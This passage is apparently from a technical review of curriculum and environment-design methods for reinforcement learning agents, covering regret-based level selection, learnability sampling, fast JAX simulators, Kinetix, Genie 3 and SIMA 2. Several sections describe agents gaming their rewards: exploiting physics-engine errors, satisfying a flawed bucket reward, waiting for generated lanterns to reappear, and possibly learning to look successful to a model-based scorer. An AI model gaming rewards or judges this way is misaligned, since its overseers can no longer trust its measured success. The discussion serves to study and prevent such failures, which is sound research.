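If the antagonist scores 0, 0.4 and 0.7 in a maze and the protagonist scores 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. In an unsolvable maze both agents score 0, so the adversary gets no reward for walling off the goal.

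Regret also rewards the adversary for starting with simple mazes. When faster solutions earn more, the antagonist's return is highest in easy mazes, so the largest difference between the two agents' returns comes from the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to build a harder one. The mazes gained more blocks and longer routes during training. Mazes from the worst-case adversary did not lead the agent to solve longer mazes.

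The researchers tested the protagonists in hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained with a worst-case adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These percentages are rough because each method had only five runs, and later experiments considerably changed the comparison with random mazes.

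### Prioritised level replay: choosing from levels already seen

PAIRED trains a network to design levels, which is a difficult learning problem in itself. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem with prioritised level replay (PLR), which leaves the generator unchanged and chooses which of its levels the agent should play again. PLR only needs to be able to recreate a level from its seed.

After each attempt, PLR scores the level by how wrong the critic was, the critic being the part of the network that predicts future reward. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction at step *t*, the one-step error is

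$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This is positive when things turn out better than the critic predicted and negative when they turn out worse. PLR adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving later ones less weight, and averages the size of the totals over the *T* steps of the attempt:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{score}_{PLR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} |A_t|.$$

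The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors lose weight. The researchers expected this score to be highest in levels at the edge of the agent's ability. An agent that only sometimes succeeds gets varying returns, so the critic's predictions are often wrong. In a level that the agent always solves or always fails, the critic soon learns to predict the return.

The program then chooses a level to replay with probability

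$$P_{replay}(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

The first part favours levels with high scores. The second favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores date from an older version of the agent. Here *c* is the number of episodes so far and $C_i$ is the episode in which level *i* last came up. For Procgen, the researchers set both ρ and β to 0.1. This β raises 1/rank to the tenth power, which gives the top level about 99.9% of the first part's probability, so PLR keeps returning to that level until the level's score drops. This ρ means that PLR spends about a tenth of its replays on levels with old scores. PLR brought no gain with either part alone.

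On the easier Procgen setting, with 200 training levels per game, PLR raised the average return on new levels by 28% over uniform sampling. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish, but replay alone did little in Maze and Heist, the two games where planning would seem most useful. Maze stayed at 5.5, and Heist went from 2.8 to 2.9. Both scores rose when the researchers also altered the images automatically.

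In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, the levels could be sorted by difficulty. PLR moved to harder levels as training went on, although it had no access to this ranking. In one set of mazes with locked doors and other obstacles, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than one trained on levels drawn uniformly from all four billion or so.

### Robust PLR: less training data and better transfer

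A large prediction error is not the same as regret. If the outcome of a level depends on luck, the critic will keep making mistakes even when the agent can't do any better. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, therefore replaced the score with two estimates closer to regret. Positive value loss counts only the occasions when things went better than predicted:

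$$\mathrm{score}_{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \max(A_t, 0).$$

The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the critic's predictions with $R_{max}$, the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level:

$$\mathrm{score}_{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left(R_{max} - V(s_t)\right).$$

If the agent once scored 0.8 in a maze and the critic now predicts 0.3 throughout, the MaxMC score is 0.5.

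They also stopped the agent from learning in newly generated levels. It still plays them, so that the program can score them and decide which to keep, but its weights change only after replayed levels. Their reason comes from game theory. They treat PLR as a game between the agent and two teachers, one that picks levels with the highest regret and another that picks at random. The random teacher draws the agent towards policies that do well on average, at the expense of the worst case. If a share *q* of training uses random levels, and returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, then at equilibrium the agent's largest regret can exceed the minimum by up to

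$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)\,q.$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the training is on random levels, this allows an excess of 1, which is no guarantee. The excess disappears when *q* is zero.

The agents trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 blocks and were then tested in eight kinds of unfamiliar maze. One of these, PerfectMaze, generates a new layout for every attempt. The table also includes REPAIRED, which combines PAIRED's adversary with replay. The figures are mean returns over ten runs, most with a standard error of about 0.1.

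| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | PerfectMaze | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case adversary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| REPAIRED | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Robust PLR learns from only half of its steps, so the last row is the fair comparison with PLR by number of network updates, and the difference there is statistically significant. Robust PLR also beat PLR at driving simulated cars around copies of 20 Formula One tracks, despite learning from half as much data.

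PAIRED did worse than random mazes in this table. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the original experiments allowed PAIRED's adversary 50 blocks but the random generator only 25. When they gave both 50 blocks, random mazes again produced better agents than PAIRED. With 50 blocks, agents trained on random mazes or with any of the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. Much of PAIRED's original advantage may therefore have come from having more blocks. How levels are chosen matters less when the generator already produces enough useful ones.

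### ACCEL: editing levels with high regret

As the number of free parameters grows, a random generator becomes less likely to produce a level at the edge of the agent's ability. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, which makes new levels by editing old ones. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL keeps the level if its positive value loss is high enough.

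This assumes that a level similar to one with high regret is likely to have high regret too. But even a small edit can change what the agent has to do. In one example, three descendants of the same maze look much alike at the start, but in one the goal is to the left, and in another a block closes the left-hand path. The agent can't rely on its first impression and has to explore.

After about 350 million steps, ACCEL agents succeeded in nearly all attempts at the hand-designed test mazes, while PLR agents succeeded in fewer than 80%. The researchers then tested the same agents in generated mazes of 51×51 squares, where an attempt can last more than 5,000 steps, about ten times as long as in training. ACCEL agents reached the goal in 53% of attempts and PLR agents in 25%, and agents trained with the other methods failed. In tests with a simulated two-legged walker on terrain that combined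 tall stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground, ACCEL agents succeeded in 12% of attempts and PLR agents in 1%.

The agents that succeeded in the large mazes approximately followed the left-hand wall, and robust PLR agents had learned to approximately follow the right-hand one. Wall-following works just as well in a large maze as in a small one, so success in a maze far bigger than those in training is not evidence of planning. These agents see only a small area around them and have no map of a new maze, so they can't plan a whole route in advance. Choosing levels by regret taught them a more general rule without necessarily teaching them to search.

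### What the equilibrium guarantee assumes

PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL each come with a proof that the agent has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. At equilibrium, the agent can't improve its return on the levels it is getting, and the level-chooser can't find levels with higher regret. For PAIRED, the two parts of the level-chooser, the antagonist and the adversary, must also have jointly found the best possible response to the protagonist. Without this coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist plays badly.

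Nothing guarantees that training reaches such an equilibrium. Networks that learn against each other may cycle through the same strategies or settle on poor ones. In the car-racing experiments, PAIRED's adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones.

The proofs also assume that the chooser maximises true regret over all possible levels, but in practice it ranks only the levels it has found, using an estimate of regret. The guarantee covers only the environments that the free parameters can describe. If the designer left out a feature that matters in the test, the agent may fail however well the training worked.

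### What the regret estimates measure

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the regret estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot with a laser range-finder has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They took an agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They then compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate on that level.

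MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with whether the agent solved a level only some of the time. Positive value loss correlated weakly with whether the agent solved a level only some of the time, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels also scored high. The agent therefore trained again on levels where it had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem, because it has to predict reward from a very limited view of the surroundings.

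The MaxMC formula makes this plausible. If the agent always solves a level for a return of 1 but the critic predicts only 0.6, the score is 0.4, although the true regret is zero. True regret is highest in a solvable level where the agent has never succeeded, but $R_{max}$ is zero there, so the score can't be above zero unless the critic predicts a negative return.

They propose a simpler score for tasks that end in either success or failure. If *p* is the agent's success rate in a level, its learnability is

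$$p\,(1-p).$$

The score *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half of the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. One can read *p* as the chance that the agent can learn something useful from an attempt, and 1 − *p* as how much it could still improve. Stooke and colleagues' task filter for XLand similarly rejects tasks that are too easy or too hard for the agent.

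Sampling For Learnability measures *p* directly instead of relying on a critic. With the default settings, the agent plays 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, without learning, and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds, with half of its levels from this set and half drawn at random, before the program builds a new set.

For the test, the researchers generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones where each agent did worst, and had it play those again, because some levels end up in the worst group through bad luck. In single-robot JaxNav, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but agents trained on levels chosen for learnability did better on their worst levels. The same was true in MiniGrid mazes, even though most methods scored about the same in the hand-designed mazes that earlier papers had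 used. With several robots, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels, and learnability sampling beat both.

These results don't show that regret itself is the wrong thing to measure. In single-robot JaxNav, the researchers could remove unsolvable levels and use 1 − *p* as a close substitute for true regret. Agents trained this way did as well as those trained on levels chosen by learnability. When unsolvable levels were left in, the agents did poorly, because an unsolvable level and a solvable one that the agent always fails both score 1.

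Learnability sampling needs a fast simulator to run its extra attempts, applies only to tasks with two outcomes, and still depends on a random generator to propose useful levels. Like MaxMC, it ignores a solvable level until the agent has solved it at least once.

Newer work still builds on PLR. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes a version that scores levels by the critic's one-step error. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's rule for choosing levels and lists positive value loss and MaxMC as typical scores, so the estimates Rutherford and colleagues criticised are still commonly used.

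### When the highest regret can't be reduced

Even when regret is known exactly, choosing environments by regret can keep training the agent where it can't improve. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one maze and the right end in the other, and the agent can't tell which maze it is in. It earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Against an opponent who picks the maze, the best it can do is choose at random, for an average of 0. Someone who knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both mazes, and no amount of training can reduce it in both.

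Suppose the environments also include ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. An untrained agent's regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a chooser that maximises regret always picks the T-mazes. The agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, even though it could do so without doing worse in the T-mazes. It still has a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and can't be reduced.

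Learnability has the same problem. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half of the time in each T-maze, so *p*(1 − *p*) is at its maximum even though there is nothing left to learn. The random levels in the other half of training would at least give the agent some practice outside the T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues solve the problem by playing the minimax regret game repeatedly. After the first game, they fix what the agent does in every situation it can encounter in the T-mazes. They then remove those mazes and play again with the remaining levels. In this second game, the agent may change its behaviour only in situations that can't arise in the T-mazes. They repeat this until the games have covered every level. They prove that regret in the earlier levels stays the same and that the largest regret in the remaining levels never rises from one game to the next.

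Their algorithm, ReMiDi, did much better than standard regret-based training in environments with a lot of irreducible regret. They present it as a proof of concept, since running games until they cover every level is infeasible when the space of levels is large. The algorithm also has to recognise whether a situation could have arisen in an earlier level, which is easy in a T-maze but much harder when the agent sees detailed images.

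### Rare levels that separate a goal from its proxy

Regret may also help with the failure in CoinRun, where moving the coin showed that agents had learned to run right instead of going for it. In standard levels, an agent that runs right and an agent that goes for the coin both reach it, so neither has any regret. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that runs past it has high regret, because it gets no reward when it could have had the full reward.

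Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and only one training level in 10,000 has it in an unusual place. Under uniform sampling, an agent that ignores moved coins loses at most 0.0001 per level on average, so the training signal to correct it is very weak. A method that picks the levels with the highest true regret would keep choosing the unusual ones, where the agent loses up to 1, until the agent learned to go for the coin.

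*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops this idea using environments that include Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, which resemble two of Langosco and colleagues' tests. The paper argues that training for the highest worst-case return leaves an agent vulnerable to goal misgeneralization. One reason, as the three-maze example shows, is that a chooser that only minimises return gains nothing by picking a level with a moved coin over an impossible one. The paper also argues that minimising the largest expected regret is necessary to prevent misgeneralization under every possible change in the distribution of levels.

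In practice, the chooser has to find the unusual levels and recognise that the agent's regret in them is high, and the formulas for estimating regret could easily miss this regret. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the critic had linked reward to the end wall rather than the coin, so when such an agent runs past a moved coin, the critic predicts a reward that never comes. Positive value loss ignores overestimates, so it may give the level a score near zero. MaxMC has the same problem if the agent has never touched the coin in that level. PLR's original score would detect the overestimate because it counts errors in both directions, though it is generally a worse estimate of regret.

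PAIRED's estimate fails in another way, because the antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist. Both may learn to run right, and the difference between their returns is then close to zero. All of these failures are less likely if the agent picks up some moved coins by accident, since even one success shows that a higher return was possible. ACCEL could then make small changes to such a level to produce more like it. But if the generator always puts the coin at the end of the level and the edits never move it, running right has no regret in any level.

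## Environment design at scale: fast simulators and learned generators

Learnability sampling plays thousands of random levels to train on a few of them, so it is practical only when each simulated step takes very little compute. The compute needed for simulation also limits who can do this research. AdA's main run took five weeks on 64 of Google's chips, which few university groups could afford. Researchers have since made simulation faster by running the simulator on the same chip as the learner. They have also begun to use trained models as generators, which can produce environments that nobody wrote rules for.

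### Putting the simulator and the learner on one chip

Traditionally, the simulator runs on a computer's main processor and the neural network on a graphics processor (GPU). Observations and actions have to be copied between the two at every step, which slows down training. Many newer simulators use JAX, a Python library that compiles programs for GPUs and similar chips. The whole training loop then runs on one chip, which simulates thousands of copies of the environment at once.

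The speed comes with restrictions. The size of every JAX array must be known in advance, and all the parallel copies have to carry out the same instructions. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) rebuilt the survival game Crafter under these restrictions, which meant capping the number of each kind of creature and simulating the full number at every step, even when most of the creatures were absent. The usual way of restarting episodes in JAX would also have generated a new world for every copy at every step, in case an episode had just ended, and thrown away more than 99% of them. *Craftax* instead generates one new world for every 16 copies, which roughly doubles the speed.

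The Craftax paper reports the speed of several environments on one machine with a single consumer GPU, including the time spent training the network. Craftax-Classic is a reimplementation of Crafter, and Craftax is a much harder game built on it. The last column is calculated from the measured speeds.

| Environment | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
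| Craftax | 266,961 | 1 hour |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 36 hours |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 49 hours |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7 days |

The comparison overstates the new environments' speed advantage because the two Craftax figures are for versions that describe the agent's surroundings in symbols, while agents in Procgen and Crafter see images. Craftax with images runs about ten times slower, so it would be only three or four times as fast as Procgen, though still considerably faster than the original Crafter.

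### What a trillion cheap steps did and didn't buy

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov et al., 2023) rebuilt AdA's kind of task as a grid world, because DeepMind has not released XLand. The agent carries coloured shapes around, and production rules like AdA's turn some shapes into others. All the rules are hidden from the agent. The generator works backwards from the goal, choosing rules that produce the objects the goal requires and then rules that produce their ingredients. Every task therefore has a chain of rules that leads to its goal, although dead-end rules can still ruin an attempt. The largest benchmarks contain three million sets of rules, built from ten colours and seven types of object.

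A simple agent trains at almost a million steps per second on one data-centre GPU and almost six million on several. At the higher rate, 25 billion steps would take just over an hour. Nikulin and colleagues note that AdA needed over a week on 64 chips for the same number of steps, though it used a far larger network and observed a three-dimensional world.

Nikulin and colleagues used this speed to train an agent for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main run, on a million of the most varied rule sets. The agent was still far from solving its weakest tasks. Its ordinary recurrent network may be one reason, since a network of that kind hardly adapted in AdA's experiments. They also tested agents on types of goal left out of training, and found a large gap between training and test performance even on the benchmark with the simplest tasks.

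Craftax tests how far an agent can get in one difficult game. Each world has nine generated floors and 65 achievements to collect. The game reshuffles potion effects every episode, so the agent must rediscover them. The best agent in the 2024 experiments was PPO with a memory. It learned the basics and often entered the first dungeon, but it almost never reached the floor below. Training for ten billion steps hardly improved on training for one billion.

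Choosing levels by regret helped less in Craftax than in mazes. Ordinary PLR beat random levels, but robust PLR only barely beat them, and no version of ACCEL did. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the Craftax generator nearly always makes good, solvable levels, so an agent loses little by training on all of them. Robust PLR also learns from fewer of its steps. One version of ACCEL, which swapped tiles at random, seems to have made levels easier instead of more useful, since the agent found diamonds in over 30% of the edited levels but in only 7% of ordinary ones.

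### Kinetix: a new body in every level

XLand gives the agent the same body in every task and changes the goal. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the same goal in every level, which is to make a green shape touch a blue one in a two-dimensional scene. The generator varies what the agent controls, which may be a car, a walking figure, a rocket or an arbitrary heap of jointed blocks.

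A scene contains only four kinds of part: circles, polygons with no dents, joints and thrusters. Some joints have motors. The agent controls every motor and thruster in the scene, and at each step it can run each motor forwards, backwards or not at all, and switch each thruster on or off. The level ends with a reward of 1 when green touches blue and a reward of −1 if green touches a red shape. Since an untrained agent rarely touches blue, there is also a small reward for getting closer:

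$$R^d_t = \kappa\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance between green and blue at step *t*, and κ is a constant that keeps this reward from outweighing the main one.

The agent sees a list of all the parts, with each one's position, speed, mass, friction and other properties. Nothing is hidden, so the agent needs no memory. Its network is a small transformer that ignores the order of the list and can handle scenes with different numbers of parts. Some of its attention heads attend only to shapes that are joined or touching, which gives the network information about how the body fits together.

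The generator builds a level by adding shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape. It ensures that each level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster, and it discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing. Some of the remaining levels may still be unsolvable, for example because a thruster is too weak to lift its load, and nobody has a practical way to check in advance whether an arbitrary scene can be solved.

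Kinetix therefore relies on learnability sampling, which keeps 1,024 of every 12,288 random levels and rejects the impossible ones because the agent never succeeds in them. PLR and ACCEL, which both used the MaxMC score, gave no improvement over random levels. This fits the earlier finding by Rutherford and colleagues that MaxMC is unreliable.

Choosing levels by learnability mattered more than the network's design. An agent that received the scene as one long vector but trained on learnable levels did better than one with the purpose-built network trained on random levels. Turning off the check for levels that are solved without the agent acting made little difference, presumably because selecting for learnability also excludes them.

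### Results on levels designed by people

Each agent trained with PPO for 5 billion steps on random levels of one size, then played unseen hand-made levels of the same size. The hand-made levels, 74 in total, include a pinball table, a catapult and copies of well-known robot-control problems. The table shows the maximum number of parts for each level size and the training time on one GPU.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
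|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, including floor, ceiling and walls | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Circles | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Joints | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Thrusters | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours per billion steps | 7 | 9 | 14 |

The agent solved most of the small hand-made levels and some of the medium ones on the first attempt. On the large levels, it improved slowly and unevenly. An agent trained on unselected random large levels did worse there than one acting at random. Matthews and colleagues suspect that a higher proportion of large random levels than smaller ones are impossible, which leaves less to learn from. On at least one medium level, which tests thruster control, performance fell as training went on.

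They also tested whether the agent can steer bodies it has never controlled. Each level had a body in the middle of an empty scene and the blue shape at a random point along the top, out of reach, so the best the agent could do was get directly underneath. Across 2,000 levels for each kind of body, an agent trained on medium levels usually ended up near the right spot with a car or a thruster-driven body, and somewhat less reliably with a snake. With randomly assembled bodies, the body's final position still correlated positively with the blue shape's position, but more weakly. This is better evidence of a general skill than the solve rates, because a body can reach a nearby blue shape by luck, but luck is unlikely to produce such a correlation across 2,000 levels.

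The random generator could in principle produce all the hand-made levels, since they use the same parts, goal and physics engine. The engine is also approximate. It pushes objects apart after they overlap, which adds a little bounce, and it can solve collisions less accurately to save time. An agent may learn to exploit these errors, and this would be counted as skill in tests on levels that run on the same engine.

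### What fine-tuning adds in Kinetix

To see whether general training helps with a particular hard level, Matthews and colleagues took the agent trained on medium levels and trained it further on each large hand-made level separately. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on each level. The fine-tuned agents did better overall and learned to control difficult versions of a hopping robot and a walking robot, which the new agents couldn't do consistently. But starting from the general agent slowed learning on one level, where a thruster-driven body has to get around large obstacles.

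The clearest case is Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from the target to get a run-up before jumping a gap. The reward for getting closer discourages this. If we ignore the discount factor, that reward adds up over an attempt to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \kappa\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) = \kappa\,(d_0 - d_T),$$

so backing up costs nothing in the end if the car then reaches the target. But a beginner that backs up and doesn't make the jump gets only the penalty. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the car starts 10 metres from the target, with the gap 4 metres ahead. Driving to the edge and stopping earns 0.4. Reversing 3 metres and staying there loses 0.3. An agent that has never made the jump has every reason to settle at the edge.

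An agent trained only on Car-Ramp never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent trained on large random levels reached it in about 5% of its first attempts, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable because those occasional successes gave PPO something to reinforce. These successes don't show that the agent foresaw the jump, since an agent with a habit of driving back and forth would also succeed now and then. Matthews and colleagues stress that general training led to success on a level that otherwise went unsolved in only 2 of the 74 cases.

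Agents trained in Kinetix can also lose general skill. In a single run that trained on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, the agent's score on the medium hand-made levels fell during the last phase.

### Environments written by a language model

The Kinetix generator can combine its four kinds of part in endless ways, but it cannot add a fifth kind or change the goal. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes each environment as a program, so a new task can have its own objects, rules and reward. A model also judges whether each proposed task is interesting, on the premise that language models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting and can replace a person sorting through the proposals.

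Regret and learnability can't reliably filter out uninteresting variations on tasks the agent has already learned. If an agent can stack three blocks, stacking four, or three of another colour, may be just hard enough to score well on learnability, and a generator could keep proposing such variations indefinitely. The count-to-a-larger-number generator that Sigaud and colleagues describe has the same defect, since its output is always new but would not interest an observer. To reject such variations, the judge has to compare each proposal with the tasks the agent already has.

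Code can describe far more than a list of polygons and joints, but the programs still depend on the physics engine they call, and the proposals depend on what the language model can generate. A judge trained on human writing may also rate tasks that sound interesting to people above tasks that would teach the agent something, such as a dull-sounding balancing exercise.

Checking the task programs that a language model writes is harder than writing them. Suppose a robot has to get a ball into a bucket. The program can run without crashing even if the robot is too weak to lift the ball. If an agent succeeds, the task is possible, but an agent can also fail at a possible task. The reward code can be wrong too. If it tests only whether the ball is within half a metre of the bucket, the agent can collect full reward by pushing the ball against the side. XLand's goals avoid most mistakes of this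 kind because they combine a few relations that DeepMind wrote and tested, whereas writing a new reward program for every task can introduce a new mistake each time.

### Genie 3: worlds generated frame by frame

A trained network can also replace the physics engine. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a Google DeepMind system that turns a written description into a world that a user can move around in. The system runs at 24 frames per second at 720p, and its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, it generates one frame at a time, taking into account up to a minute of what came before. Users can also change the world while it is running by giving written instructions, a feature that NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes as "promptable world events".

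All of these figures come from the developer, as does the claim of "unprecedented diversity", which is a description rather than a measurement. The worlds look more varied than anything XLand or Kinetix can produce, but an agent may only have to walk to a landmark in both a forest and a city street. In that case, the two differ about as much as two Procgen levels with different artwork. Google has since opened a prototype, *Project Genie*, to paying subscribers in the United States, so people outside the company can see where it fails.

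Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that Genie 3 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, often fails to produce legible text unless the description includes it, and supports only minutes of interaction. Jackson, in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, adds that agents can't yet respond properly to every event in these worlds or to each other. That rules out most of the multiplayer games that made up XLand.

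Speed is another obstacle to using Genie 3 for training. At 24 frames per second, a single world would need about 16 months to produce a billion frames, while Craftax runs a billion steps in an hour. Running many copies would help, but each would need its own share of expensive hardware. Genie 3's time limit is also an obstacle, because AdA's longest episodes lasted over half an hour.

A world produced by a learned generator such as Genie 3 comes with no goal, no reward and no guarantee that a task is possible in it. Its errors may also be easy to exploit. In an ordinary simulator, a lantern stays where the agent left it because the program stores its position. Genie 3 has to reconstruct the lantern from earlier frames, so if the lantern is out of view for long enough, it may move or disappear. An agent rewarded for finding lanterns could learn to turn away and look back until one appears,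 a strategy that would be useless elsewhere.

### SIMA 2 and what its pretraining hides

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested a Google DeepMind agent in Genie 3 worlds. The agent sees the screen, receives a written instruction and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. It can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user. It began as Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, which can also interpret images. The team trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, with a smaller set of examples to which another Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the result. To avoid impossible tasks, they kept only those that a person could finish within the time limit.

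SIMA 2 was trained in three research environments and seven commercial games. In these, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them.

The team then tested SIMA 2 on games it had never played. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with only two for SIMA 1. It also beat SIMA 1 by more than 10% in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The tests were hard for people too. Those with general gaming experience but no practice in these two games succeeded on roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. The evidence from Genie 3 is much thinner. SIMA 2 walked to chosen landmarks in a range of realistic natural and urban scenes, and SIMA Team present this as a qualitative demonstration.

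Only one of SIMA 2's ten training environments was new since SIMA 1, which had nearly the same variety and could hardly do anything in the unfamiliar games. These results therefore can't show that training in many worlds produced the improvement. The main change was the pretrained model, though the team also changed the training data and added reinforcement learning. Minecraft is also widely discussed on the internet, and the team chose it partly to see how much Gemini's existing knowledge of the game would help SIMA 2. ASKA is a fairer test because it came out only in 2024.

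Some of SIMA 2's abilities clearly come from Gemini. It follows instructions in German and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. When a user asks for the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it goes to the red one, without having had to learn the colour of tomatoes from a game.

Pretraining alone isn't sufficient. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after the team had worked on the prompts. SIMA 2 therefore learned something essential from play, but that could be mainly how to turn an intention into mouse movements, which one or two games might teach as well as ten. Measuring the contribution of variety would require training copies of the same model on equal amounts of play from one, three and ten games, then comparing them in a game that none had seen.

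SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 practise without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks that look achievable from the current situation, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on these scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, its scores rose above 50 on every task and above those of human players on some. The team reports that SIMA 2 can also improve itself in Genie 3 worlds.

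This supplies the goals and rewards that a generated world lacks, but it adds another component that can be wrong. The model scores attempts from video, so one that only looks successful may earn as much as one that succeeds. The team adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, but training can push the agent towards behaviour unlike anything in that set. The rising scores in ASKA come from the same kind of model that supplied the training signal, so they don't rule out the possibility that the agent learned to look successful without succeeding. ASKA does have on-screen messages that a separate program can check. In a Genie 3 world, one trained model generates the scene and another scores the agent's success, and there is no stored record of events to check either model against.

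## How performance changes with the number of environments

We can't tell from the SIMA 2 results how much its variety of games contributed. For several other generators, researchers have trained the same network on smaller and larger sets of environments, then tested it on environments that were in none of the sets.

If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments reduces how much an agent practices in each one. An agent that spreads 10 million attempts evenly over 100 environments makes 100,000 attempts in each, but only 1,000 in each if there are 10,000 environments. Experiments that fix the total therefore measure the combined effect of more variety and less practice per environment. If the practice per environment is fixed instead, the agent with 10,000 environments gets a hundred times as much training in total, and that alone could improve its performance.

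### AdA's two pools of tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (AdA) uses the largest task pools. The Adaptive Agents Team trained agents on a pool of 200 million tasks and on a pool of 25 billion, then tested them on held-out tasks. The small pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the large pool combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The large pool therefore has 125 times as many tasks, but only 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games.

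The numbers of worlds and games probably matter more than the number of tasks. A run of 100 billion steps, like AdA's main run, would contain about 150 million episodes, assuming about 190 steps per trial and 3.5 trials per episode, the middle of the ranges used in training. That is fewer episodes than there are tasks in even the small pool, so an agent drawing tasks at random from either pool would see most of them at most once. But it would see each world in the small pool about 38,000 times and each game about 3,000 times. In the large pool, it would see each world about 3,000 times and each game about 300 times. These are rough estimates, because AdA's curriculum deliberately repeats some tasks.

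At both network sizes the team tried, agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, which reflects the tasks an agent finds hard. The larger network gained more, and the team suggests this is because large networks are especially prone to overfitting to a small pool. A large network may also be able to learn more from additional worlds and games. The generalisation gap for each pool would help to decide between these explanations.

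Two pool sizes can show that more tasks helped, but not what the curve looks like. Suppose the distance between an agent's score and 1 shrinks as a power of the number of environments *N*:

$$1 - \text{score} = c\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

If the agent scored 0.60 with the small pool and 0.68 with the large one (invented numbers), the exponent would be

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.40/0.32)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}.$$

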